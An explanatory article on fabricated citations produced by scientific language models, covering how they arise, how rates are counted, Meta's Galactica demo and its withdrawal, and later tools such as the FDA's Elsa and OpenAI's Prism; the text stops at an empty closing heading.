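# Release norms for scientific language models after fabricated-citation failures

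## What a fabricated reference is, and what releasing a model involves

A fabricated reference is a bibliographic entry for a work that does not exist. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes write such entries when people ask for sources or a draft paper. Much of the literature calls them "hallucinated citations". They became a question of release practice in November 2022, when Meta released Galactica, a language model for science, as a public demo and withdrew it within three days. Before launch, a developer decides how to test a model's references, what to tell users about the failures, and how much of the release it could later undo. Most of the people who will encounter the false references have no part in those decisions.

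### What a reference does

Scientific papers build on earlier papers, which they list as references. Ansorge (2026), in *From existence checking to semantic auditing*, gives citation two roles, crediting the people who had an idea and letting others verify a claim. A reader who doubts a claim can find the cited paper and check whether it reports what was claimed. Credit matters because recognition by peers is the main reward in science, and citation is the most common form of recognition.

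The harm a fabricated reference does to a reader depends on where the paper cites it. Cohen and Yagel (2026), in *Did you cite your sources?*, describe what references do in each part of a medical paper. Those in the introduction justify doing the study, and those in the methods section support the use of questionnaires and statistical procedures taken from others. If the reference for a questionnaire is fabricated, the reader cannot tell whether anyone ever validated the questionnaire.

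In a 2026 letter to *The Lancet*, excerpted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues treat every reference as an implicit claim that a source exists and that it supports the text, and either part of that claim can be false.

### Four ways a citation can fail

A hypothetical paper makes the failures easy to compare. Suppose Marsh and Oyelaran published "Caffeine and reaction time in night-shift nurses" in the journal *Sleep and Work* in 2017 and reported that nurses reacted faster after coffee.

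- A fabricated reference cites a work that nobody wrote, such as "Marsh and Delgado (2019), 'Caffeine and medication errors in night-shift nurses', *Sleep and Work*". Marsh and the journal exist in the example; the paper does not.
- A corrupted reference gives wrong details for a real work: Marsh and Oyelaran's title, but with the year 2014 and a third author who had nothing to do with it.
- An unsupported citation has every detail right, but the work does not back the sentence. Someone writes that caffeine prevents medication errors and cites Marsh and Oyelaran, who measured only reaction time.
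- A citation of a retracted paper relies on a work that its journal has withdrawn. *Sleep and Work* retracts the 2017 paper in 2020 over unreliable data, and a review in 2024 still counts it as evidence.

A database lookup catches most fabricated references. The checker searches an index such as Crossref or PubMed for the DOI, a permanent identifier for a published work, or failing that, the title. Ali and Elawady (2026) start with this step in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, their procedure for examining student dissertations. They then compare authors, year, journal and page numbers with the record, which exposes corrupted references. A person or program has to read the relevant passage to check whether the work supports the claim, and they advise doing this only for a sample, starting with the citations that support the central claims.

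A lookup can identify a retracted paper if the database carries the retraction notice, but you have to read the citing text to tell whether its author relied on the paper or was discussing its withdrawal.

Lookups can flag real references and miss fabricated ones. Because databases have gaps, Ali and Elawady have a person check missing entries instead of rejecting them automatically. In their small pilot, which planted ten non-existent references among 100 citations, Google's Gemini Flash 3.5 missed one whose title closely resembled a real paper's. A citation to a real paper that doesn't support the claim will pass any lookup. Ansorge, who works on water resources, describes a published passage that credits recent papers with the term "virtual water", although John Antony Allan introduced it in the 1990s.

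Unsupported citations are also much older than language models, so an unsupported citation by itself is poor evidence that an author used AI. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) found 46 studies of the problem, covering about 32,000 quotations or references.

Studies differ on where to draw the line between fabricated and corrupted references. Topaz and colleagues, in the *Lancet*, count a reference as fabricated when its title matches no existing publication. Ansari used a broader category. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises Ansari's set of 100 "fabricated citations" from papers at the AI conference NeurIPS as including 66 total fabrications and 27 references with only some details corrupted. Many of those 27 might not count as fabricated under the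 *Lancet* definition.

### How a language model writes a reference

A language model produces text from left to right, scoring each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The model generates references the same way, without looking them up in a catalogue. After "Marsh and", the likely continuations are surnames that often appear near "Marsh" or the topic, and the year is likely to be followed by a title in the field's usual vocabulary. *GhostCite* (2026) gives an example from machine learning, where the surname "Vaswani" and the conference "NeurIPS" are so strongly associated with the field that a model can easily combine them in a reference to a paper nobody wrote.

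Fabricated references follow a recognisable pattern in which each part looks correct on its own. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes real journals paired with titles that appear in no index, surnames from the right field combined into author lists that belong to no paper, and titles that nearly paraphrase real ones.

Temperature is the setting that controls how far the draw strays from the likeliest token. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

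$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose three surnames have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The top-scoring surname's probability rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 51% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, that probability approaches 100%. This makes the output more repeatable but not more accurate, since the most likely surname may still be wrong.

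People who test models cannot always control the temperature. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026), a study of references in neurocritical care, used commercial chat pages that have no temperature setting. It warns that the same prompt may produce different references the next time, so a single run is only one sample of a model's output.

The stage at which a model is tested also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how developers first train a base model on enormous amounts of text. A base model only continues text, so if it is given the heading "References", it will write a list of them. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions, and can also teach it abstention, which means declining when it has no source to offer. Developers then build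 a product around the model. In the report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. A fabrication rate measured on the model alone may therefore be quite wrong for the product, and vice versa.

Of these additions, retrieval affects references most directly. Software searches a database or the web and places the results in the text that the model continues, so the model can copy the correct title and authors, though it can still make mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked three models with web search for the bibliographic entries of 931 real papers. Of the details they scored, such as year or page range, the models left out 10.1%, invented 1.8% and took 1.0% from some other real source. Because each request named a real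 title, the experiment measured corruption and was very unlikely to produce a wholly fabricated work. For 12.2% of the best-known papers, GPT-5 answered without using its search tool.

A retrieved source does not necessarily support the answer either. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), a paper on health information, cites an evaluation in which answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even when the models had retrieval.

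### Forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the ways of releasing a model along a scale from fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the system, to fully open, where anyone can download every component. Five forms of release matter most for scientific tools. In the table, "weights" means the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, which a person needs to run the model.

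| Form of release | What users get | What the developer can still change or take back |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Files to run on their own machines | Can stop distributing the files and publish a corrected version; cannot delete copies or make anyone update |
| Public demo | A free web page that runs on the developer's servers | Can alter the model, add filters or close the page |
| Access on request | Use by approved people, through a server or a download | Can revoke server access; cannot recover downloaded files |
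| Paid interface (API) | A connection through which customers' own programs send requests to the model | Can update the model, limit use, cut off a customer or retire the service; does not control what customers build around it |
| Finished product | A model packaged with a user interface, often with search | Can change any part, for example by adding a reference check without retraining the model |

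Releases differ most clearly in whether the model stays on the developer's servers or people can download it. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the release of weights irreversible. Platforms such as Hugging Face can take the files down, but copies that people have stored or reposted survive, and other developers who built on the model inherit its flaws. By contrast, the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to every user at once. Developers also have no central point from which to observe how people use a downloaded model, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). To learn how often an open model was fabricating references for its users, a developer would have to rely on outside reports or its own tests.

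Access on request is a weak compromise when approved users receive the model's files. Solaiman calls gating unreliable in that case because researchers share material within their own circles and the developer cannot fully monitor them. Her example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI meant to release in stages, beginning with a hosted version. The weights leaked after 12 days.

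A staged release works better while the model stays on a server. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends giving access to a few selected organisations first, while the provider can still update or shut down every running copy with little disruption, and widening access later.

How much control a developer keeps over a release is separate from how many people it reaches. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, point out that available weights may be little use to someone without the hardware. They estimate that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, requires at least eight specialised processors costing about $200,000 in total, not including servers. A demo needs only a browser, and a simple interface attracts people with no technical background. So a demo, the form of release a developer can close most quickly,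 may also show invented references to the most readers in its first days. Whichever of the five forms a developer chooses, it cannot recall a reference that a user has already pasted into a manuscript.

### Rates and their denominators

The fabrication rate is the share of references that are fabricated. Published figures often divide by something other than the number of references, which gives very different numbers for the same failures.

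If a tool returns ten references per answer and fabricates 5% of them independently, the chance that an answer contains at least one fabricated reference is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. If the fabrications are instead concentrated in answers where every reference is false, only 5% of answers are affected. The rate per reference is 5% in both cases, but a user who needs a reading list with no fabricated references cares about the rate per answer.

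The rate in published papers also depends on whether references or papers are counted. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports that an audit by Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references out of 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000. These appeared in 2,810 of 2.47 million papers, or about one in 880. For early 2026, NDTV's *Thousands of medical papers found citing studies that never existed* reports about 57 fake citations per 10,000 papers, while Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives a rate equal to about 36 per 10,000. The higher figure appears to count references and the lower one papers. A single paper can contain many fabricated references, and one in the audit had 18 among its 30.

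A model's fabrication rate also depends on whether declined requests are counted. Suppose a model receives 100 requests for one reference each, declines 60 and fabricates eight of the 40 references it gives. Its fabrication rate is 20% per reference but 8% per request. A rival that answers all 100 requests and fabricates 15 references has a rate of 15% on both measures, so it looks better than the first model only when the rate is calculated per reference.

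Accuracy can also be measured by individual detail instead of by whole reference. Rao and Callison-Burch found that 83.6% of individual details were correct, but only 50.9% of entries were correct in every detail.

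## Meta's Galactica demo and its withdrawal

On 15 November 2022 Meta released Galactica as a free public demo and as weights that anyone could download. The accompanying paper included test results for the model's citations. Meta closed the demo two days later. The paper and later remarks by the people responsible make it possible to compare what the developers had measured with what the public got.

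### A model meant to hold the literature

Galactica comes in five sizes, the largest with 120 billion parameters. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes a training text of 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from 48 million scientific papers. For about 40 million of those papers, the text included only the abstract, since much of the literature is not open access. Most of the rest came from encyclopedias, textbooks, computer code and databases of molecules and proteins. The team selected and filtered these sources instead of taking text from the web at large, and trained the model on the whole collection just over four times.

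Taylor and colleagues based their argument for storing the literature in a model's weights on the volume of research. In May 2022, the preprint server arXiv received an average of 516 papers a day. A search engine can find documents, but a person still has to write the review article that connects them. Taylor and colleagues thought a language model could make those connections, because training combines many papers in one set of weights, where the model can associate facts that don't appear together in any one paper. They acknowledged that the same process can blend facts wrongly, which they called hallucination. They saw a strong case for adding retrieval but left it to future work, and they described a way to verify the output as critical for any production use.

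In Galactica's training text, the team replaced each citation with the cited paper's title and first author's surname, placed between opening and closing reference markers. A user could type a sentence and add the opening marker, and the model would generate a likely title. The team used Galactica to recommend missing citations for the paper that introduced the model.

### What the citation tests counted

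Taylor and colleagues ran three tests of whether the model could name the right paper. For two, they collected concepts and the papers that introduced them, then gave the model a prompt such as "In this paper we use ResNet method", followed by the opening citation marker. For the third, they took passages from arXiv papers outside the training set, cut each one off just before a citation, and asked the model for the paper cited there. This test is strict because several papers can often support the same sentence.

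| Test | Prompts | Galactica, 120 billion parameters | Best search system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning concepts | 644 | 51.9% correct | 30.9% correct |
| Concepts from other fields | 110 | 69.1% correct | 17.3% correct |
| Passages from arXiv papers | 1,869 | 36.6% correct | 8.2% correct |

The team compared Galactica with three search systems. One matched keywords against each paper's title and abstract and against snippets of text that cited it. The other two compared the meaning of the prompt with each paper's title and abstract, and the team had trained one of these further on 10 million passages and the papers they cite. Galactica beat all three in every test, which the team presented as evidence that a model's weights could replace document storage and retrieval.

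The score counts only correct answers, however, and doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. A search system's wrong answers are still real references because they come from an index, whereas Galactica could name the wrong real paper or invent one. Across the three tests, the largest model gave about 1,500 wrong answers to 2,623 prompts, and the paper does not separate the real references from the invented ones. A score of 51.9% is compatible with any fabrication rate from zero to 48.1%. Readers could easily overlook this. Omar Sanseviero, who worked at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, criticised much about the release in a thread posted as osanseviero (2022), but listed "50% citation accuracy" among the model's strengths.

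In an appendix, Taylor and colleagues did sort wrong citations into "hallucinated" and "incorrect", which presumably means invented papers and real papers that were the wrong ones. They tested two smaller models of 6.7 billion parameters each, one trained to cite by title and the other by an alphanumeric code assigned to each paper. The table gives some of the results for 1,705 machine-learning methods, grouped by how often the dataset cites each method's paper.

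| Citations of the paper in the dataset | Titles: correct | Titles: hallucinated | Titles: incorrect | Codes: correct | Codes: hallucinated | Codes: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% | 54.5% | 31.7% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 94.7% |
| 10–24 | 43.0% | 15.8% | 41.2% | 38.8% | 3.0% | 58.2% |
| 100–499 | 64.6% | 8.3% | 27.1% | 63.5% | 1.0% | 35.4% |
| 500 or more | 78.6% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 78.6% | 0.0% | 21.4% |

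For papers that the dataset cites only once, the title model invented more than half of its answers. In a companion test on the names of 4,735 datasets, the share of invented answers was 62.5% for papers cited once and 6.1% for those cited at least 500 times. The appendix omits the number of prompts in each group, so readers can't use it to calculate an overall fabrication rate.

Using codes instead of titles would have given users far fewer fabricated references but many more irrelevant real ones, which a database lookup does not catch. The code model rarely produced a code that belonged to no paper, but for little-cited work the code nearly always belonged to the wrong paper. The team chose titles because they gave more correct answers, and noted that titles were more prone to hallucination "at lower scales". The largest model may well have invented fewer references than the one in the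 appendix, given that accuracy on machine-learning concepts rose from 7.0% for the smallest Galactica to 51.9% for the largest. But the team released the largest model without publishing how often it invented references.

### Three days of public testing

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 399* dates the incident to 15 November 2022. Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022) reports that visitors to the demo could type a prompt and receive a literature review, an encyclopedia article, lecture notes or an answer to a question. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, advertised the references in a launch-day tweet, which said that a user could type a text and Galactica would generate a paper with relevant references and formulas. MIT Technology Review quoted the tweet in a report that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

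Within hours of the demo's launch, scientists were posting examples of its errors. MIT Technology Review and Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* both reported that the demo made up papers and sometimes attributed them to real authors. In a news report reposted by World Culture Pictorial, the writer asked for lecture notes on bone biology, found them bad enough to fail a college course, and thought many of the demo's references were fabricated. The report also quotes Carl Bergstrom, a University of Washington biologist who studies how information spreads, calling Galactica a "random bullshit generator".

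Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, asked Galactica about subjects he knew. On 17 November he wrote that every answer was "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". He warned of an era of "deep scientific fakes", as AI Business' *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science* reported. Aaron Snoswell and Jean Burgess describe a similar experience in The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*. When they asked for explanations of concepts from their own research, the model used the right vocabulary but mixed up the details of related algorithms. They objected that an explanation is useless if only an expert can tell whether it is correct. A fabricated reference is easier to expose, but only if the reader thinks to look it up.

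Some of the best-known examples came from absurd prompts. Users got Galactica to write an article on the history of bears in space and another about a fictional paper on the benefits of eating crushed glass. LeCun called this casual misuse. Janelle Shane, of the blog AI Weirdness, replied that people looking for something have to name it, and a tool that produces a result whether or not the thing exists is no help. She asked for a citation for the first proven demonstration of room-temperature fusion, which has never happened, and received a nonexistent book, *A History of the Laser* by "Malkin".

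Shane's example is weak evidence about the demo. Meta had already closed it, so she used a version with about 1.3 billion parameters on Hugging Face, and her question rested on a false premise. But her example does expose a problem that Meta's tests could not have caught, because every test prompt had a real paper as its answer and none checked whether the model would abstain when there was nothing to cite.

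These reports are all examples that people chose to share, often because they were funny or alarming. They show that the demo invented references, but its fabrication rate remains unknown because none of them includes a count of how many references a tester requested and how many were fabricated.

The demo filtered content by topic. It rejected requests about racism and AIDS, and Sanseviero complained that it also removed content about queer theory. None of the accounts mentions a check on references.

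Critics disagreed about how deep the problem went. Chirag Shah, who studies search technology at the University of Washington, told MIT Technology Review that models like Galactica capture patterns in strings of words and give a false sense of intelligence. The Next Web's *Meta takes new AI system offline because Twitter users mean* called language models fundamentally unsuited to tasks that need accuracy. On that view, no warning label or better interface would have made the demo acceptable.

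Sanseviero was glad that Meta had published the weights and offered a demo, because both let outsiders find faults. But he objected that the announcement presented research as a finished product, the pages looked too much like real papers, the disclaimers were unclear, and users had no way to flag errors. Meta could have fixed all of these problems without a better model.

### The case for the demo

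Meta had warned that Galactica could hallucinate. Ross Taylor, the paper's lead author, later said the demo carried four disclaimers about this. The model card, Meta's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, lists researchers as the main intended users and cautions against production use without safeguards. It describes the model as "often prone to hallucination", especially on less-cited concepts, and adds that training on high-quality academic text does not prevent this. It specifically warns about citations. However, few visitors to the demo are likely to have read the card, which Sanseviero described as "somewhat hidden" in the project's code repository.

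Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president of AI research, defended the release a year later in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). She said Galactica was a research project with a low-key release, but people judged it as a product for writing their papers, which Meta never intended. She conceded that Meta had probably misjudged expectations and should have published a guide to responsible use.

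LeCun's launch-day tweet had encouraged the expectation that Pineau regretted. Taylor also told Nathan Lambert, in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, that the team had an agreement with Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers, to build a "co-pilot for writing papers". An author who needed a citation would prompt for one. Pineau may have been right that the demo was not that product, but generating references for papers was clearly part of the plan.

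Pineau also told VentureBeat that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training, but the article gives no figures. The nearest evidence in the paper is a multiple-choice test of 817 questions about common falsehoods, which does not cover references. Galactica chose the true answer 26% of the time, slightly more often than Meta's general-purpose model OPT (21%) and another open model, BLOOM (19%).

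Lambert, an AI researcher, called the backlash overblown. He pointed out that Galactica appeared before developers and users had settled on norms for language-model demos, so people held it to a standard that did not yet exist. This is a reasonable defence of the people involved but a weaker defence of the release, because the team's own appendix had already shown a model of the same family inventing titles.

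Taylor criticized the launch more harshly than Lambert did. In a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced, he wrote that the team of eight was overstretched, had "lost situational awareness" and had released the demo of a base model "without checks". The team had hoped to learn what scientific questions people would ask and use them in further training. Taylor complained that journalists tested the model outside its domain, but added that "we should have known better".

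He told Lambert that the team hurried because it wanted to get ahead of much larger competitors, and because even a premature demo would quickly bring in real prompts. He doubted that a better model would have changed the reception, given Meta's reputation at the time.

### The demo's temperature

Explaining the bad references, Taylor told Lambert that citation had worked "really well" in the model, but that the team had raised the temperature to 0.7 for the demo to improve the generated text. According to a bracketed note in the transcript, this made citations less accurate.

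The explanation is plausible, because prose and references need different settings. A sentence can continue in many acceptable ways, and some randomness keeps a long article from becoming repetitive. The title of a particular paper has only one correct continuation at each step. Suppose a title is 12 tokens long, and at every step the correct token has a single rival whose score is lower by 2. At a temperature near zero, the software always picks the correct token and the title comes out intact. At a temperature $T$, the chance of getting all 12 right is

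$$\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-2/T}}\right)^{12}$$

which is about 51% at a temperature of 0.7. Each step succeeds about 95% of the time, but the errors accumulate. Real titles are less fragile than this, since a model that has memorised one becomes almost certain of the ending after the first few words. Little-cited papers are the most exposed, because the model's preference for the correct words is weaker.

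The published citation scores may not describe the demo, because Taylor and colleagues don't give the temperature they used in their tests. If it was near zero, as is common when there is one right answer, 51.9% was probably near the best the demo could do, and nobody has published the demo's own score. Running the same 644 prompts at the demo's temperature of 0.7 would have shown the difference before launch. The team could also have kept 0.7 for the prose and lowered the temperature inside references, since the software could detect the markers that open and close them.

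Besides temperature, the tests and the demo differed in who wrote the text before each citation. In the tests, people had written it, and it concerned something real. In the demo, the model often wrote the surrounding article as well, so it could be generating a reference to support a claim it had just made up. Repeating the tests at the right temperature would still have missed this problem.

Temperature also cannot explain every fabricated reference. The smaller title model in the appendix invented many of its answers under unclear test conditions. Taylor was speaking well after the event about a project he had led, and he offered no measurements. But his account is unusually easy to check because anyone with the hardware can still run the released model at both temperature settings.

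### Why the demo closed, and what stayed available

Meta took the demo down on Thursday 17 November. LeCun tweeted that it was no longer possible to have fun by casually misusing the demo, and asked, "Happy?" Most accounts say the demo lasted three days, counting both the Tuesday and the Thursday, but the newsletter article *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model* gives two.

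Meta has said little publicly about why it withdrew the demo. When MIT Technology Review asked for a reason, Meta pointed to a tweet that thanked people for their feedback and announced a pause. A year later, Pineau told VentureBeat that the purpose was to make sure people "were not misled into using it". Taylor told Lambert he was not sure he could discuss the reasons, and suggested that people would be astonished by the true ones.

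The role of fabricated references in the withdrawal is therefore uncertain. Testers had also complained about racist text, false science and the topic filter. Any of these, or a reason Meta never disclosed, could have mattered more. OpenAI launched ChatGPT two weeks later with a similar tendency to make things up, and kept it online. So Galactica is weak evidence that invented references alone will force a developer to withdraw a tool. The paper and Taylor's account do show that a team can measure citation accuracy, publish the result and still launch without knowing how often its tool invents a reference.

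Meta withdrew only the demo. Its statement invited researchers to keep using the models, and Shane ran her tests on one of them after the demo had gone. In July 2026 Hugging Face still offered the largest model, with 701 downloads in the previous month. Meta could have repaired the demo, but it could not control the released models. Although the weights carry a non-commercial licence and the model card's warning, whoever runs them chooses the settings. Some of the sample commands on Meta's Hugging Face page set the temperature to 0.5.

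## AI science tools released since Galactica

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, thirteen days after Meta closed the Galactica demo. Like Galactica, it often gave answers that sounded true but were not, as VentureBeat recalls. OpenAI admitted this in its launch announcement and called the problem "challenging" to fix. ChatGPT stayed online. It reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months and had 100 million weekly users a year after launch.

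The warning cannot explain why ChatGPT stayed online, because the Galactica demo carried four warnings. The developers' promises may explain more. Meta had advertised Galactica as a tool that wrote papers with relevant references, so an invented reference was a failure at its main task. ChatGPT was a general chatbot, and references were one of many things people might ask it for. Meta's reputation may also have contributed.

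Because ChatGPT was so popular, even a modest fabrication rate could produce many false references. If 1% of 100 million weekly users each asked for ten references, and the model fabricated 5% of them, users would receive 500,000 fabricated references a week. Both percentages are illustrative, but a two-day demo could hardly have produced that many. However, OpenAI could replace the model and add web search while people kept using the service.

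### Llama's application form

The reaction to Galactica changed how Meta released its next major model. On 24 February 2023, the company announced Llama, a family of general-purpose base models, and asked researchers who wanted the weights to fill out a form. Meta decided on each request case by case. Asked why the form was necessary, LeCun replied that after Galactica people "threw vitriol at our face" and said the model would destroy the fabric of society.

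A week after Llama's launch, someone posted a download link for the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face and later to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Both complied, but people already had copies that could not be recalled. In July 2023 Meta ended its policy of approving each user, after less than five months, and released the next version, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed many commercial uses.

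The form controlled who received Llama, but an approved researcher who asked it for sources ran the same risk of getting invented references as someone with a leaked copy. Pineau's other remedy was a guide to responsible use. Such a guide can include advice to check every reference, but it can give the expected rate of false references only if the developer has measured it.

### Elsa at the Food and Drug Administration

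The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs and medical devices. On 2 June 2025 it launched Elsa, an AI assistant for its staff. It had planned to launch the tool on 30 June, according to *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool ‘Elsa’ ahead of schedule* (Al-Faruque, 2025). The agency said that Elsa significantly improved its operations and that it would add capabilities in response to staff feedback. One of the first uses was to speed up reviews of clinical protocols, which are companies' plans for their trials.

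When the FDA launched its AI tool Elsa, it said that Elsa relied only on internal documents and that agency experts remained fully responsible for verifying information before publishing it or basing a decision on it, according to SAN's *FDA develops its own AI for clinical reviews, investigations and more*. The risk of invented references was already public knowledge. SAN notes that the Trump administration's *Make America Healthy Again* report had recently cited studies that do not exist.

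Two days after Elsa's launch, *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that some staff found it accurate and helpful for daily tasks, while others said it could give wrong answers. In July, current and former employees gave CNN a harsher account. According to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*, three of them said Elsa had made up studies or misrepresented real ones. One said that anything they had no time to double-check was unreliable.

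Another employee complained of losing time to "heightened vigilance", according to Futurism. Checking references can take up the time Elsa is meant to save. If Elsa saves a reviewer an hour on a summary with ten references, the reviewer gains ten minutes overall when each reference takes five minutes to check, but loses ten when each takes seven. False references may well take longest, since a reviewer who can't find a study has to search further before concluding that it doesn't exist. Futurism also reports that when staff challenged Elsa about a nonexistent study, it produced an apology and a reminder to verify its output.

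The first of the FDA's assurances may also have been weaker than it sounded. NBC Palm Springs (2025) reports that Elsa lacked access to many documents that reviewers need, and employees told CNN that it failed on basic questions, such as how many times a company had applied for approval. A model can still generate an answer from its training when its documents do not contain one. This is only a guess about how Elsa went wrong, but it would reconcile the agency's claim about internal documents with the employees' reports that Elsa made up studies.

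Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's head of AI, acknowledged the problem. The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents* quotes him comparing Elsa to many other large language models. Makary, the FDA commissioner, said that staff did not have to use AI tools. Walsh's comparison is fair, but a well-known weakness is a reason to measure it before launching a tool a month early. Voluntary use protects employees who distrust Elsa, but it gives no choice to a colleague who receives a summary from someone who trusted it.

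The employees spoke anonymously and gave no counts, so Elsa's fabrication rate is unknown. Their complaints also mix fabricated references with unsupported citations. Still, their accounts are in some ways better evidence than those of Galactica's testers, because they used the tool for their own work and had little reason to look for funny answers.

### Prism and the scientist's responsibility

OpenAI launched Prism on 27 January 2026. It is a free online editor for scientific papers with the model GPT-5.2 built in, and it resembles the "co-pilot" that Galactica's team had planned with Overleaf. The model can draft and revise text using the whole manuscript, including the equations and bibliography. OpenAI's *Introducing Prism* (2026) says that scientists can also search for relevant literature, for example on arXiv, and incorporate it into the paper. Prism was available immediately to anyone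 with a personal ChatGPT account.

OpenAI's launch post for Prism contains no warning about invented references and no test of how often they occur. The subject came up at a press briefing where an OpenAI employee showed Prism finding papers and formatting the bibliography. Kevin Weil, then the company's vice-president for science, said that "none of this absolves the scientist of the responsibility to verify" the references (Edwards, 2026, *New OpenAI tool renews fears that “AI slop” will overwhelm scientific research*).

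There is a good argument for Weil's position, since scientists put their names on their papers and are usually best able to judge whether a source supports a sentence. But Edwards contrasts Prism with reference managers such as EndNote, which have formatted citations for more than 30 years without inventing them. Their users had to check for misspelt names and wrong page numbers, but not for papers the software had made up.

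Checking that a paper exists requires no scientific judgement. Because Prism runs on OpenAI's servers, the company could look up every reference as the model inserts it, and leave the scientist to judge whether the paper supports the text. OpenAI didn't state in its launch post whether Prism does this, or whether the model can add a reference from memory when a scientist asks for a better paragraph instead of a literature search. In Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment, GPT-5 sometimes did not use its search tool even when its only task was to find bibliographic details.

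Critics of Prism worried more about the number of papers than about their references. Edwards cites a December 2025 study in *Science* that found that researchers who used language models produced 30% to 50% more papers, depending on the field. Complex prose that a model had probably written did worse in peer review than complex prose by people. The study did not measure fabricated references, but if the share of papers containing them stayed the same, a 50% rise in output would give editors and reviewers 50% more such papers to catch.

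Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, met a similar objection in 2024 when it announced The AI Scientist, an autonomous research system. A journal editor wrote on the website Hacker News that they would have rejected the system's papers for containing so little that was new.

Prism also has benefits. Edwards thinks such tools could help scientists who are not fluent in English publish good research. Nikita Zhivotovskiy, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, with no connection to OpenAI, already used GPT-5 to polish text and catch mathematical typos. A model can do all of this without supplying references, so a developer could prevent it from adding any reference that did not come from a database and still keep much of what scientists value in a writing tool.

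### Missing credit in OpenAI's mathematics

A paper or an announcement can also misrepresent the literature by leaving something out. In October 2025 Weil wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Olson (2025) explained in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had taken existing answers from the internet, and Weil deleted the post. Unlike the citations Galactica fabricated, these sources were real, but Weil presented other people's solutions as new. Described correctly, the result would have been good evidence that the model could search the literature.

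OpenAI was more guarded about First Proof, a later set of research problems. In OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, the researcher James R. Lee credits a model with two solutions and, "in our estimation", at least three more. The company also disclosed that its staff had sometimes suggested strategies to the model. In 2026 another OpenAI model did solve an open Erdős problem about distances between points. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* cited Weil's deleted post as a reason for scrutiny of the proof.

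Credit became an issue again that summer, when OpenAI released ten results by an early version of its model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it then wrote a version of each proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The proofs passed, but within days mathematicians complained that two of the most exciting results used earlier ideas without proper credit.

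*OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, by Howlett, shows that the two complaints differ. One result improved the best estimate of how densely balls can fill a box in spaces of 1,000 or more dimensions. The proof depended on an argument that Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published in 2016, but the paper presented it as original. Miller accused OpenAI of research misconduct and called the omissions systematic.

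The other result concerned groups, which are sets of mathematical objects that combine according to fixed rules. Mathematicians had long wondered whether simpler groups can approximate every group in a particular way, and the model found a group that they cannot approximate this way. Its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, both co-written by Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a Cambridge mathematician, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper. He criticized the company's publicity, which had claimed that there had been no progress on the main result for any of the ten problems in at least a decade.

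OpenAI reworded the announcement. That answers Fournier-Facio's objection better than Miller's, which was about the paper itself.

Lean could not have prevented either complaint, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who thought of it first. A reference checker would not have helped much more, because it looks up the references a paper lists, and Miller's paper was not cited where the argument needed it. Thom himself called the group-theory result creative, so experts can admire a model's mathematics and still have to work out whose ideas it used.

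### The 722 manuscripts

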